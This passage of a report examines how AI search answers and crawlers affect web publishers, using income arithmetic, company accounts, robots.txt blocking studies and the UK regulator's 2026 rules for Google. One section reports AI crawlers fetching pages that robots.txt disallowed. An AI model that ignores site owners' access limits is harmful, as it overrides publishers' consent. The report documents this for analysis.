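Advertising prices can also rise when many sites lose traffic at once, because advertisers have fewer pages to choose from. After losing 20% of its visits, the gardening site would need $18.75 per thousand pages instead of $15 to earn its $30,000 again.

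Subscription income is less safe than it looks in the table. Existing subscribers keep paying when search traffic falls, but some cancel every month and the site has to replace them. Suppose 7,000 people pay $10 a month, 3% of them cancel each month, and 210 new subscribers take their place, half of whom found the site through search. If 40% of search visits disappear, only 168 people subscribe each month. After a year the site has about 6,570 subscribers, 6% fewer than before, and the number keeps falling towards 5,600. Over several years, the site loses about 20% of its subscription income, the same share as it lost of its advertising income.

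### What company accounts show

People Inc.'s figures are unusually useful because the company separates income that depends on visits from income that doesn't. Its parent company, IAC (2026), reported that People Inc.'s sites had 18% fewer visits in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Income from those visits fell only 1%, to $150.5 million, so each visit brought in about 7.4 cents, up from 6.1 cents.

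Part of that increase came from a 15% rise in performance marketing, which includes commissions when readers buy something through a link. Advertising grew 1%, because higher prices and sales not tied to visits made up for fewer ad views.

Visits to the company's main sites have fallen faster since then, and advertising income has started to follow. Each figure is a change from the same quarter a year earlier:

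| Quarter | Visits to main sites | Digital advertising income | All digital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q3 | Down 6% | Down 3% | Up 9% |
| 2026 Q1 | Down 17% | Up 1% | Up 8% |
| 2026 Q2 | Down 22% | No change | Up 6% |
| 2026 Q3 | Down 26% | Down 8% | Up 2% |

Over the two years to the third quarter of 2026, visits fell by about 30% and digital advertising income by about 11%. The 2025 figures come from Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* and *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*, and from a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

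*Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) reports two explanations from Tim Quinn, the chief financial officer of People Inc. He said the company had kept prices up by selling website advertisements in packages with social media posts and live events, and that advertisers were paying more for good content because it was becoming scarcer on the web. A small site can't easily copy the packages because it has no events to sell. Scarcity helps only sites that advertisers already prefer, and it depends partly on other publishers losing traffic too.

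In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc.'s digital income rose 2%, but only because licensing income grew. According to Rijo, licensing income rose 49% to $52.7 million, an increase of about $17 million. All other digital income fell by about $12 million, so total digital income would have fallen by about 4% if licensing had stayed level. The licensing figure includes Apple News and other partners as well as AI companies, so it doesn't show how much AI companies paid.

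Other companies' accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how much the type of income matters:

| Company | Total income | Advertising | Licensing or subscriptions | One-off items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | Down 5% | Digital advertising down 8% | Licensing up 49% | Its parent's casino shares lost $1.12 billion in value |
| Ziff Davis | Down 5.6% | Down 7.7%, including performance marketing | Open to licensing deals | $29.6 million write-down |
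| USA TODAY Co. | Down 7.4% | Indirect digital advertising down 32% | Digital-only subscription income grew | Gains on asset sales, a tax benefit and reorganisation costs |
| Chegg | Down 40% | Not its main business | Weaker traffic cut into subscriptions | None reported |

Ziff Davis lost 37% of its Google referrals but only 7.7% of its advertising and performance marketing income. By the arithmetic above, that would be consistent with about a fifth of this income depending on visits from Google. The share could be larger if higher prices offset part of the loss.

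At USA TODAY Co., the worst fall was in indirect digital advertising, which the company sells through automated exchanges and recommendation services. The company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner, and a Google policy from June against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. This advertising income fell by about $12 million in the quarter, which is the most that fewer referrals could have cost the company in this category. Total income fell by about $41 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of that to print and commercial work. The company's adjusted profit fell 36%, nearly five times the percentage fall in its income, as happens when most costs stay the same.

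Chegg, which has sued Google, sells study help to students, mostly by subscription. Its income fell to $46.5 million in the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) links the fall to weaker traffic. StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) reports a steeper fall, of 50.7%, in the previous quarter. But a student who can get homework help from a chatbot has less reason to pay Chegg, even if Google sends as many visitors as before. Chegg is therefore a better example of income lost to competition from AI than of income lost because fewer people visit.

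Profit figures can be a poor measure of what lost visits cost, because one-off items can affect profit more than traffic does. People Inc.'s parent company lost $687.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely because its stake in MGM Resorts, a casino company, fell in value. In the first quarter, People Inc.'s operating profit fell by $32.8 million, but the year before had included a one-off gain of $36.2 million from giving up office space. Ziff Davis's write-down lowered the recorded value of businesses it had bought but used no cash.

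Falling search traffic doesn't always reduce advertising income. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reports estimates that search supplied 37% of visits to The New York Times' sites in 2025, down from 44% in 2022. The newspaper's digital advertising income still grew 20% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Digiday, while BuzzFeed's advertising income fell 11%.

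### Small sites that lost most of their income

The worst losses were at small sites that had little income besides advertising. Scott Lapatine, who founded the music site Stereogum, wrote in November 2025 that it had lost 70% of its advertising income that year. He mostly blamed Google's AI Overviews, but added that Facebook and X had hurt the site by showing posts with links to fewer people. Academic work by Xu and colleagues cites Stereogum as a site that attributed the loss to AI Overviews, but leaves out Lapatine's complaint about Facebook and X. His account is an informed owner's judgement, and nobody has measured how much of the 70% each company caused. Stereogum planned to replace some of the income with paid subscriptions, playlists for members and a tip jar.

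The Planet D, a travel blog founded in 2008, closed in 2025. According to AdExchanger, its owners told Bloomberg that they lost half their traffic in the months after AI Overviews launched and laid off staff to survive. Traffic then fell another 90%. If that was 90% of the remaining traffic, the blog had about 5% of its original traffic when it closed.

AI Overviews alone are unlikely to have caused the blog's 95% loss. In the experiment that hid Overviews from some people, even the top result lost only about half its clicks when an Overview appeared above it. At that rate, a site would have kept about half its search visits even if Google had shown an Overview on every search. The blog may have been affected more than most sites, since travel questions are easy to summarise, but lower rankings or fewer visits from other sources probably also contributed.

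Charleston Crafted, a home improvement blog, told Bloomberg that it lost 70% of its traffic between March and May 2024. The timing fits the AI explanation even less well in this case, because Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May, when most of that period had passed. A change in Google's rankings would fit better.

Charleston Crafted is still good evidence of how losing traffic affects income, whatever caused the loss. Its advertising income fell 65%, almost as much as its traffic, so higher advertising prices did little to protect it. At People Inc., advertising income fell about a third as much as visits over two years. A blog that relies on automated advertising has much less control over what it earns from each visit than a company with its own sales staff.

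These sites became known because their losses were extreme, so they aren't typical of small publishers. Chartbeat's figures, in which small sites lost 60% of their search traffic, are a better guide. A site that got 80% of its visits from search and all of its income from advertising would lose 48% of its income if its search traffic fell by that much.

### The cost of serving crawlers

AI crawlers also add to a site's costs, because its server has to send them pages. For a site made mostly of text, the added cost is usually small. Suppose crawlers fetch two million pages a month from the gardening site, as many as its human visitors open. At 264 kilobytes a page, the size of the Time article that Lane received as an ordinary browser, they download about 528 gigabytes. At five cents a gigabyte, an invented but plausible hosting price, that adds $26 to the monthly bill. Even ten times as much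 would be less than 5% of the $6,000 the site lost in advertising.

Bandwidth costs are higher for sites with large image or video collections. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs collecting images for AI models.

Wikimedia also found that bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Popular articles cost Wikimedia less to send because it keeps copies in data centres close to readers, but crawlers also open obscure pages, which have to come from its central data centres.

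Besides paying for bandwidth, publishers need someone to notice when crawlers are slowing the site, work out which ones are responsible and limit them. A small site like Matthias Ott's may have nobody to do this. Wikimedia carries no advertising, so these costs affect its finances more directly than lost page views do, although fewer visitors may also mean fewer donors.

### A fee that would make good the loss

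An answer engine could in principle pay websites for the clicks its answers take away. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each AI Overview took about 0.23 clicks from websites according to the April draft, or 0.25 according to the June version. At the gardening site's three cents a visit, 0.23 clicks are worth about 0.7 cents, so a fee of that size per answer would cover the loss. If five sources split the fee equally, each would receive about $1.40 per thousand answers.

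That is still much more than a charge per crawl would raise for a page that an answer engine uses often. At the break-even rate, a page used in a thousand answers would earn $1.40, compared with one cent from a single paid crawl.

The right fee depends on what a visit is worth. A publisher loses about 0.5 cents per answer if a visit is worth two cents, as at the recipe site, and about 1.7 cents if it is worth 7.4 cents, as at People Inc. Some of the affected pages, such as government pages and Wikipedia articles, have no advertising income to lose. Xu and colleagues detected display advertisements on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited.

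An equal split would also send some of the money to the wrong sites. In the experiment, the first ordinary result lost 0.11 clicks per search. At three cents each, those clicks were worth $0.0033, more than twice an equal share. Sites that an Overview cites from outside the first page of results probably had few clicks to lose. To compensate sites accurately, an answer engine would have to pay some that its answer didn't cite.

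Google could afford such a fee. If it handles five trillion searches a year, roughly the figure it gave in 2025, and shows an AI Overview on 40% of them, a fee of $0.0069 per Overview would cost about $14 billion a year. That is 5% to 6% of what Google earns from search and other advertising at its current rate. The real cost would probably be lower, because visits earn less in many countries than in the United States and many pages have no advertisements.

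Google now pays small sites far less than the break-even fee. Several small and midsize sites in its AI contribution pilot received less than 0.1% of their advertising income, which would be under $30 a month for the gardening site. The spread of AI Overviews in the year to July 2026 cut clicks from Google to an average website by an estimated 11%. If all the gardening site's search visits came from Google, that drop alone cost it about $1,650 a month.

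A publisher may have to accept less than the break-even fee because refusing a lower offer wouldn't bring the visits back. The gardening site would be better off accepting any payment larger than its serving costs, unless it could get a larger one by refusing.

### Whether less income means less content

In theory, a publisher that earns less from each article should stop producing the ones that no longer cover their costs. If an article costs $300 to produce and earns $15 per thousand page views, it needs 20,000 views to break even. After a 20% fall in traffic, popular articles are still profitable, but one that used to get 20,000 views gets 16,000 and earns $240, so it loses $60.

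Cheaper production can cancel this effect. If AI tools cut the cost of the article to $240, it breaks even again. Such a saving is more realistic for a summary of published facts than for a courtroom report or a comparison of ten lawnmowers, where most of the cost is in attending court or testing the mowers.

The best evidence on large newspapers shows no fall in production, at least in the early years. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2026) combined traffic figures with job advertisements and archived copies of websites. They found no sudden drop in advertisements for editorial jobs after generative AI arrived, and their share of new job advertisements rose. Text and article pages also grew no faster, so large publishers had apparently not started using AI to publish more text.

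Interactive elements on publishers' pages increased by 68.1% relative to retail websites, and advertising and targeting technology increased by 50.1%. The study doesn't establish publishers' motives, but they may have been trying to earn more from each remaining visit. That would help explain why their income fell less than their traffic.

These findings don't rule out a later decline. The study's traffic data end in mid-2025, just before search's share of page views began its steep fall. Job advertisements show a company's hiring plans but not its layoffs. The editorial share can also rise while the number of editorial jobs falls, if other jobs fall faster.

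Business Insider told employees in December 2026 that it would cut about 25% of its staff, after cutting 21% in May 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). Together, the two cuts would leave about 59 of every 100 jobs if nothing else had changed, but the company also trimmed its newsroom between them. Its chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social platforms "send less reliable traffic" and that AI was answering more questions directly. During the 2025 cuts, his predecessor had said that 70% of the business was sensitive to changes in traffic.

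Baesler's memo gives management's explanation. AdExchanger cites estimates that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews didn't exist for the first two of those three years, so AI answers can't be the whole explanation.

Cuts elsewhere have several causes too. Ziff Davis plans to reduce its workforce by 10% by the end of 2026, but AI now writes more than 90% of its proposed code changes, so it may need fewer programmers regardless of its traffic. People Inc. cut 195 jobs in October, about 6% of its workforce. *People Inc. Cuts 195 Staffers Across Print and Legacy Web Brands* (Knapp, 2026) reports that most were in print and older web businesses, and that the company had hired 320 people earlier in the year. People Inc. may be producing fewer web articles but more video and events, and we can't tell that from the number of jobs.

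Some publishers may produce as much as before but put more of it behind paywalls, where readers who don't pay can't see it. Business Insider is building newsletters, videos and events around its leading journalists, and plans a premium subscription for early 2027 that will include its scoops and analysis.

Forums are less exposed to lost visits because their users write for free. Reddit's advertising income rose 54% to $847 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*), although its visits from search were falling by October. If that income fell, users could still write about their holidays there. But they often discuss articles that publishers paid for, and they would have fewer of these to discuss if publishers lost income.

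If content has already disappeared, it has most likely been from independent sites. A travel blog has no print magazine or events business to cover its losses in a bad year, and often has no staff left to cut. Zhao and Berman's evidence on output covers large newspapers, so it would not include a closure like The Planet D's.

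## Does blocking AI crawlers help the sites that do it?

The news industry's technical standards body monitors about 500 publishers, and about half of them ask at least one AI crawler to stay out. There is little sign that blocking has brought readers back. Large newspapers that began blocking in 2023 and early 2024 lost about 7% of their visits, though the loss faded within months. Newer research suggests that sites lose some visits when they block search crawlers, but few or none when they block training crawlers.

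### Who blocks whom

In November 2026, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the standards body IPTC, used publishers' robots.txt files to count how many block AI programs. It listed 51% of publishers as blocking none of the 63 programs it tracks and 24% as blocking more than 20. About half of the publishers that block any of these programs therefore block more than 20.

Some AI companies run separate crawlers for separate jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search function, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question calls for it. A site can refuse the first and admit the second:

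```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

Many publishers do this. The table gives the share of the IPTC's publishers that block each crawler from the whole site:

| Company | Training | Search | Fetching for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Anthropic | 37.5% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Perplexity | No separate crawler listed | 29.7% | 18.7% |

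At least 18% of these publishers must therefore block OpenAI's training crawler without blocking its search crawler. FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consultancy, found the same split when it read the files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. Thirty-nine blocked GPTBot completely, and 23 of those allowed OAI-SearchBot at least some access. FT Strategies chose the 70 to show a range of practices, so they aren't a representative sample.

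Other counts differ mainly because they cover different sites. A BuzzStream study reported by Search Engine Journal found that 62% of major American and British news sites blocked GPTBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 25% of the 1,000 most visited websites did, and 13% of the top 100,000. The share was above 14% for news sites but only 4% for shopping sites, which can profit from an agent's visit.

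Some of these blocks took little thought. Liu examined about 202,000 sites that rank well in American searches and found that 11% blocked at least one AI crawler. More of them blocked Google-Extended than any other name. Sites list that name in robots.txt to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their pages. Nearly two thirds of the sites blocking Google-Extended got the rule from a Cloudflare setting that adds rules against a list of AI crawlers with one click.

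Blocking Google-Extended has no effect on AI Overviews, which rely on Googlebot. Before September 2026, Overviews cited sites that blocked Google-Extended on 40% of the results pages where those sites ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that blocked nothing. All 70 publishers in the FT Strategies sample gave Googlebot at least some access. The blocks that publishers use therefore don't affect the AI feature that has probably reduced their clicks the most.

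### What happened to newspapers that blocked

Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and the Daily Mail. They used archived robots.txt files to find when each site first blocked a crawler connected with OpenAI's GPT models. About 80% of the sites blocked one at some point, starting in mid-2023. The comparison ends before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so those summaries can't have caused the differences Zhao and Berman found.

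The researchers used a version of difference-in-differences that suits sites that start blocking at different times. They compared each newspaper that had started blocking with newspapers that hadn't yet but later did. If one newspaper started in September and another in December, the second served as a comparison for the first until December.

Leaving out newspapers that never blocked AI crawlers makes the comparison fairer, because those newspapers may differ from the others in ways that affect their traffic. Visits to early and late blockers had followed similar trends before the early ones acted. Zhao and Berman also checked for other changes to robots.txt at the same time and found that no newspaper had changed its rules for Googlebot or Bing's crawler. Such a change could have reduced visits from search.

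The estimated loss has shrunk considerably since the first version of the paper:

| Version | What the researchers counted | Fall in visits after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Monthly visits estimated by Similarweb, possibly including some bots | 23% (range 16% to 30%) |
| December 2025 | Monthly visits by a panel of American households on desktop computers | 14% (range 2% to 24%) |
| April 2026 | Weekly visits in three separate sets of traffic estimates | About 7% |

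In the April version, the fall appeared within six weeks of a block and faded after about 20 weeks. The 7% is the better estimate because it doesn't depend on one company's traffic data. But the estimate shrank by more than half between versions, which shows that it is sensitive to the choice of data and method, and it could change again in the next version.

The December version also covered smaller publishers, using data on the 500 news sites that the household panel visited most. After blocking, visits fell by about 9% at the 33 largest sites and rose by about 60% at those ranked 34th to 164th. For the rest, the estimate ranged from a fall of about a fifth to a doubling, which is too wide to show whether visits rose or fell.

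Blocking a chatbot is unlikely to have given medium-sized publishers 60% more readers. Some of them had only about one visit a day from the panel, and those that blocked early may have been growing for other reasons. The estimated loss at large publishers comes from the same method, so it also warrants caution.

### Why visits might have fallen

Chatbots sent newspapers too few readers for blocking them to explain a 7% fall that way. Even in December 2025, chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views, and in 2023 ChatGPT didn't yet have its present search function, which arrived in October 2024.

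Zhao and Berman suggest that blocking makes a newspaper less visible in AI answers, so people become less aware of it and visit less often. That could happen if the chatbot had been opening the newspaper's pages to answer questions. The explanation is weak for sites that blocked only the training crawler, because blocking doesn't remove a newspaper's articles from models already trained on them, and a new model takes months to train.

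Part of the fall in traffic may have been fewer bot visits, since estimates of total visits can include automated ones. That would help explain why the December version found a larger fall in Similarweb's figures than among households. Fewer bot visits can't explain the fall in the household panel, which records people's browsing.

The timing of the blocks could also bias the results, because newspapers chose when to block, and one that expected a bad autumn might have moved sooner to protect its work. With only 30 sites, a few unusual ones can move the average. The comparison group also shrank as more newspapers blocked, so the later estimates, including the fading after 20 weeks, depend on fewer sites.

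Even if blocking did cause the loss of visits, it might still be worthwhile. A 7% fall that lasted 20 weeks would reduce a newspaper's visits for the year by 2.7%. If half of its income depended on visits, it would lose about 1.3% of that year's income. The known licences with AI companies bring in roughly 0.5% to 1% of income a year, so a newspaper that won one by blocking could recover the loss within about three years, but most publishers have no such licence in prospect.

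### Later tests

Chatbots link to websites much more now than they did in 2023, so a site could lose more traffic by blocking them. At a Digiday conference in September 2025, one publisher said its search team had noticed rising referrals from chatbots and asked colleagues not to block them (Digiday).

Whether blocking hurts a site's traffic seems to depend on which crawler it blocks. Liu reports a finding by Lin (2026) that news sites fall in traffic rankings when they block OpenAI's search crawler but not when they block its training crawler. This fits the fact that only the search crawler helps ChatGPT find pages to link to. Rankings compare sites with one another, so they don't measure how many visits a site lost.

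*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) is the clearest later test. It used robots.txt records and monthly traffic estimates up to December 2025 to compare about 2,300 news sites that blocked Perplexity's search or user-requested crawler with sites that had not. Blocking cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46% to 48%. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the sample is far larger than 30 newspapers.

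Perplexity supplies only about 0.002% of publishers' traffic, so a fall of nearly half in its referrals means a typical publisher loses about one visit in 100,000. Losing every chatbot referral would reduce traffic more, though probably still slightly.

Most publishers lose little directly by blocking chatbots, and admitting them puts little traffic at stake. A site that gets unusually many readers or subscribers from one chatbot has more to lose, and it can check its own records before deciding.

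### How often crawlers ignore robots.txt

Blocking through robots.txt works only if crawlers comply, and some don't. TollBit estimated that 30% of the pages AI bots collected in the last quarter of 2025 were disallowed by robots.txt (Digiday). For the first half of 2026, it found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified on European sites reached disallowed pages (PPC Land). The second figure covers one type of bot in one region, so the lower figure doesn't show that compliance has improved. TollBit sells publishers ways to control and charge bots, so it has an interest in showing that robots.txt is not enough.

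In experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Zhao and Berman cite, bots obeyed strict robots.txt rules less often than lenient ones, and some AI crawlers rarely checked the file.

Citations in AI answers are another, less direct source of evidence on this. Goodie, which sells services for improving visibility in AI answers, counted citations of The New York Times, which blocks AI crawlers. It found none from ChatGPT or Gemini and one from Claude, but 37,642 from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and 4,303 from Perplexity. It also found 8,007 from Google's AI Overviews, but these don't show that Google broke a rule, because AI Overviews rely on Googlebot, Google's search crawler.

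BuzzStream analysed four million citations in March 2026 and concluded that whether AI systems cite a site has much less to do with crawler access than most publishers think (PPC Land). An earlier investigation described in CJR found that many chatbots seemed to use material from sites that had blocked them.

A citation doesn't prove that a crawler ignored a block, though, because the AI company may have a licence. The Associated Press has an agreement with OpenAI, but FT Strategies found that the news agency blocks GPTBot completely and partly restricts OpenAI's other crawlers. OpenAI can receive the articles through a private feed instead. In Goodie's count, 80% of the Associated Press's citations came from ChatGPT.

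The traffic studies measured robots.txt rules, which may explain why blocking Perplexity cut referrals from it by only about half. A site whose server refuses AI crawlers could keep more of its text out of AI answers but also lose more of the links to it.

### When one publisher refuses, and when both do

The effect of blocking AI crawlers also depends on what other publishers do. Suppose the recipe site and one rival are the only websites that explain how long to boil an egg, and either page is enough for a good answer. An answer engine gets 10,000 questions about this a month, and in 200 cases the person follows a link to a source.

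If both sites refuse, the answer engine has to use weaker sources. Suppose 1,000 people a month then give up on its answer and find one of the two sites through an ordinary search. Each site's monthly visits depend on both decisions:

| | Rival admits the answer engine | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe site admits it | 100 each | Recipe site 200, rival 0 |
| Recipe site refuses | Recipe site 0, rival 200 | 500 each |

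If only the recipe site blocks the answer engine, it loses its 100 visits and the answer stays just as good. If both sites block it, each gets 500 visits. Neither would then gain by letting the engine in, because that would cut its visits to 200.

The agreement is stable because the answer became much worse. If only 300 people gave up on the answer, each site would get 150 visits if both kept the agreement, but either could get 200 by breaking it. With these numbers, the sites can rely on each other to keep the agreement only if more than 4% of people give up on the answer.

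Refusing together also lets the sites charge the answer engine for access. Suppose the engine loses five cents of income for each of the 1,000 people who give up. It would pay up to $50 a month to get good egg pages back, but it needs only one of the two sites. If the recipe site signed alone, it would lose $10 of visits and gain $4, at two cents a visit, so it would accept any payment above $6. Its rival would then get nothing, so the rival might sign first for less. If the two sites negotiate together, they can refuse any offer below the $16 they would jointly lose and ask for as much as $50.

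Thousands of sites would have to refuse AI crawlers together, which would be very hard to organise. Liu similarly argues that threatening to leave Google's AI Overviews does little for a site that another can replace, but more for publishers who act together or have something unusual. A week after Google let sites leave Overviews without a penalty in ordinary search, Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the sites that block AI crawlers.

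Agarwal and Sen add that leaving doesn't bring back many readers either, because Google still shows an answer above the links. The 500 visits in the example depend on the answer getting worse, and losing one site rarely makes it worse.

The Perplexity study supports the first part of the example. When one publisher blocked Perplexity, the visits it would have received went mainly to publishers of similar size. A site's own referrals rose by about 52% for each increase of ten percentage points in the traffic-weighted share of similar-sized rivals that blocked.

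The evidence on whether blocking makes AI answers worse is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that 85% to 97% of the outlets blocking each AI service had good ratings for accuracy. The sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average. But Perplexity still sent people to more reliable sites than ordinary search did, so it could evidently find other good sources.

The effect of blocking may depend on the subject. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites research in which AI answers got worse in specialised fields, but not on general knowledge, when major publishers refused access. A medical publisher whose articles have few substitutes is in a better position than a recipe site.

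A publisher can most clearly gain from blocking AI crawlers, even if other publishers don't, when its reporting is exclusive. Suppose a local newspaper discovers that the mayor has been selling public land to relatives, and 10,000 people ask an answer engine about it. If the newspaper lets the engine's crawler in, it might get 200 visits. If it blocks the crawler, the engine has no other source, but some of those people may look for the story themselves. If a tenth of them do, the newspaper gets 1,000 visits, and the company that runs the engine has a reason to pay for access.

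A site that blocks AI crawlers keeps its advantage on an exclusive story only until another site retells it. A newspaper that breaks stories every day keeps more bargaining power than one with a single scoop, because an answer engine that depends on other sites' versions will always get the news late.

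## What courts and regulators have decided

Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to let websites opt out of its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search results. In the United States, a federal judge has dismissed three lawsuits over much the same complaint. None of these decisions requires Google to pay publishers or settles whether AI answers infringe copyright.

### The choice before 2026

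Blocking Googlebot removed a site from ordinary search as well as from AI answers. Google offered finer settings, but Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains that none of them kept a page out of the AI features without also affecting its ordinary listing. The closest was a tag called nosnippet, which keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the extract under the page's link. The recipe site would have appeared in the results with only a title, while its rivals had descriptions.

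| Setting | Effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Google can't fetch the page for an answer | The page usually drops out or loses its description |
| A noindex tag | The page disappears | The page disappears |
| A nosnippet tag | Google doesn't use the page's text | The link stays but loses its extract |
| Blocking Google-Extended | None, though it limits the training of Gemini models | None |
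| Google's new control, from June 2026 | The site's links and content disappear | None |

Google told an American court that publishers could always opt out of indexing. That was true, but few publishers could afford to do it.

### What the British regulator ordered

A 2024 law lets the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, write rules for a company with "strategic market status", meaning one with entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital market. The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The CMA says the status doesn't imply anti-competitive behaviour, so it didn't have to prove that Google had broken the law.

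On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the rules for publishers. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives the regulator's reasons and its replies to the companies that responded to the consultation.

Google must let publishers stop it from grounding AI answers in their pages, whether across a whole site, in one directory or on a single page. Page-level control matters because summaries hurt some pages more than others. The recipe site could withdraw its page on boiling times, which an Overview can replace, but leave in its long account of testing twelve egg timers, which might gain readers through a link. Google objected that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly to keep up with such choices. The CMA had seen no evidence of that and pointed out that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes.

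Google must also let publishers keep their pages out of model training. The CMA's first draft didn't cover fine-tuning of the models behind Google's search features. Many publishers called this a loophole, since Google could have fine-tuned a model on the same articles it was no longer allowed to ground answers in. Google replied that restricting fine-tuning could make it worse at judging how relevant those pages were, because it used the same models for ranking. The CMA added fine-tuning anyway, and Google later said it didn't expect to need an extra control for it. The rule doesn't require Google to remove anything a model has already learned from.

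Google may not rank or display a site differently in ordinary results to punish it for opting out. Some publishers feared that Google might lower their ranking in other countries, so the CMA added a clause forbidding that. The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers shown to people in the UK.

Google also may not get around a publisher's refusal by, for instance, paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets, which are free for anyone to take. Publishers objected that some of these datasets contain articles that may have been copied illegally. The CMA replied that its concern was what Google collects through its own crawler. This leaves a gap, because refusing Google does not affect copies of a publisher's articles that are already in someone else's archive.

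### Figures, credit and deadlines

Publishers need to know what Google's AI features bring them to decide whether to opt out. Google must therefore report, separately from the rest of search, how often a site's pages appear in these features, how often people click, and the resulting click-through rate. It doesn't have to report figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode separately, although many publishers asked for this. Google argued that separate figures would be misleading because people now move so freely between the two.

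Google must also label visits that come from its AI features. A newspaper can then check whether those readers stay or subscribe, instead of relying on Google's definition of a quality click. The CMA preferred labelling to making Google disclose its own measures of quality, partly because publishers would trust their own figures more.

Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and to give users a clear way to reach it. The CMA's draft had referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said that identifying those sources was inherently difficult and that it might have to display dozens of irrelevant ones. The CMA dropped the phrase. By September, Google was attempting almost exactly that judgement in a payment pilot run under its own rules.

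The CMA refused a special complaints process for misattributed articles, because Google's index covers several billion websites and even a small share of them could generate an enormous number of complaints. A publisher unhappy with how Google uses one article can withdraw that page.

Most of the duties took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026. Google has nine months, until March 2027, to provide page-level controls for grounding. It must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months in the first year, then annually if the regulator is generally satisfied.

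### Payment and consent

Several publishers wanted more than the right to opt out. Some said Google should have to ask permission before using their work in AI. Others wanted the CMA to move straight to fair payment terms, because Overviews are so prominent that many publishers wouldn't dare to opt out.

The CMA kept the opt-out and left copyright to the government, which is still working on its AI policy. The CMA expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position, and says it will introduce further measures if needed to ensure "a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers". That threat may help publishers in negotiations, but until the CMA introduces such measures, Google can still replace a publisher that opts out.

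The rules also cover only Google. The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research group, objected that Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding while its AI rivals were subject only to ordinary copyright law. That difference fits the CMA's reason for acting, which is that publishers can refuse OpenAI's crawlers without disappearing from Google, but it would be odd if the aim were to protect publishers from AI answers in general.

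### Why Google still has one crawler

Many publishers asked for a simpler remedy, which was to require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then admit the search crawler and block the AI crawler on its own server. It could also see in its logs how often Google came for AI purposes, which might help it set a price. One trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers.

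The CMA agreed that this would work, but considered it no more effective than good controls and much more expensive, because Google would have to fetch much of the web twice. Publishers said the extra load on any one site would be small, but the CMA found that the total across all the sites in Google's index would be large. It didn't accept that Google's existing specialist crawlers proved the change would be easy, because they crawl far less. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its other crawlers combined.

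The regulator also doubted that a second crawler would make Google easier to police. Once Googlebot has copied a page for search, Google could pass the copy to its AI systems internally, whatever the second crawler had done, so somebody would still have to inspect those systems.

This last point is right, and it answers the claim that separate crawlers would let publishers enforce their choice without help. But publishers could also have counted a second crawler's visits and charged for them, which the controls don't let them do. The CMA considered that information unnecessary for its aim of giving publishers a meaningful choice, but it was the main attraction for publishers who want to be paid per crawl. The finding on cost is also harder for outsiders to check, since it rests partly on Google's own estimates.

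### Google's new control

Google began testing an opt-out with British sites in the same week as the CMA's decision, and began acting on site owners' choices on 17 June. The setting is in Search Console, and every site is included unless its owner opts out.

According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, an excluded site gets no links in AI features such as AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI parts of Discover, and Google doesn't use its pages to ground the answers there. Most excluded content disappears from these features within days. An owner can also make a different choice for part of a site, so the recipe site could exclude everything under `/eggs/` and keep the rest in. Owners won't be able to choose page by page until the 2027 deadline.

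Exclusion leaves a good deal in place:

- The site's ranking in ordinary search stays the same.
- Google may still use the pages to run Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand language.
- Training continues unless the owner also blocks Google-Extended.
- Google still shows AI answers on the same subjects, using other sites, and warns that their content may look similar.

The final item limits what a site can gain by leaving the Overview. Suppose the recipe site gets 50 visits from 1,000 searches, four of them through links in the Overview. If it leaves, it loses those four visits. It gets more visits through its ordinary link only if Google stops showing an Overview for the search or shows one that satisfies fewer people.

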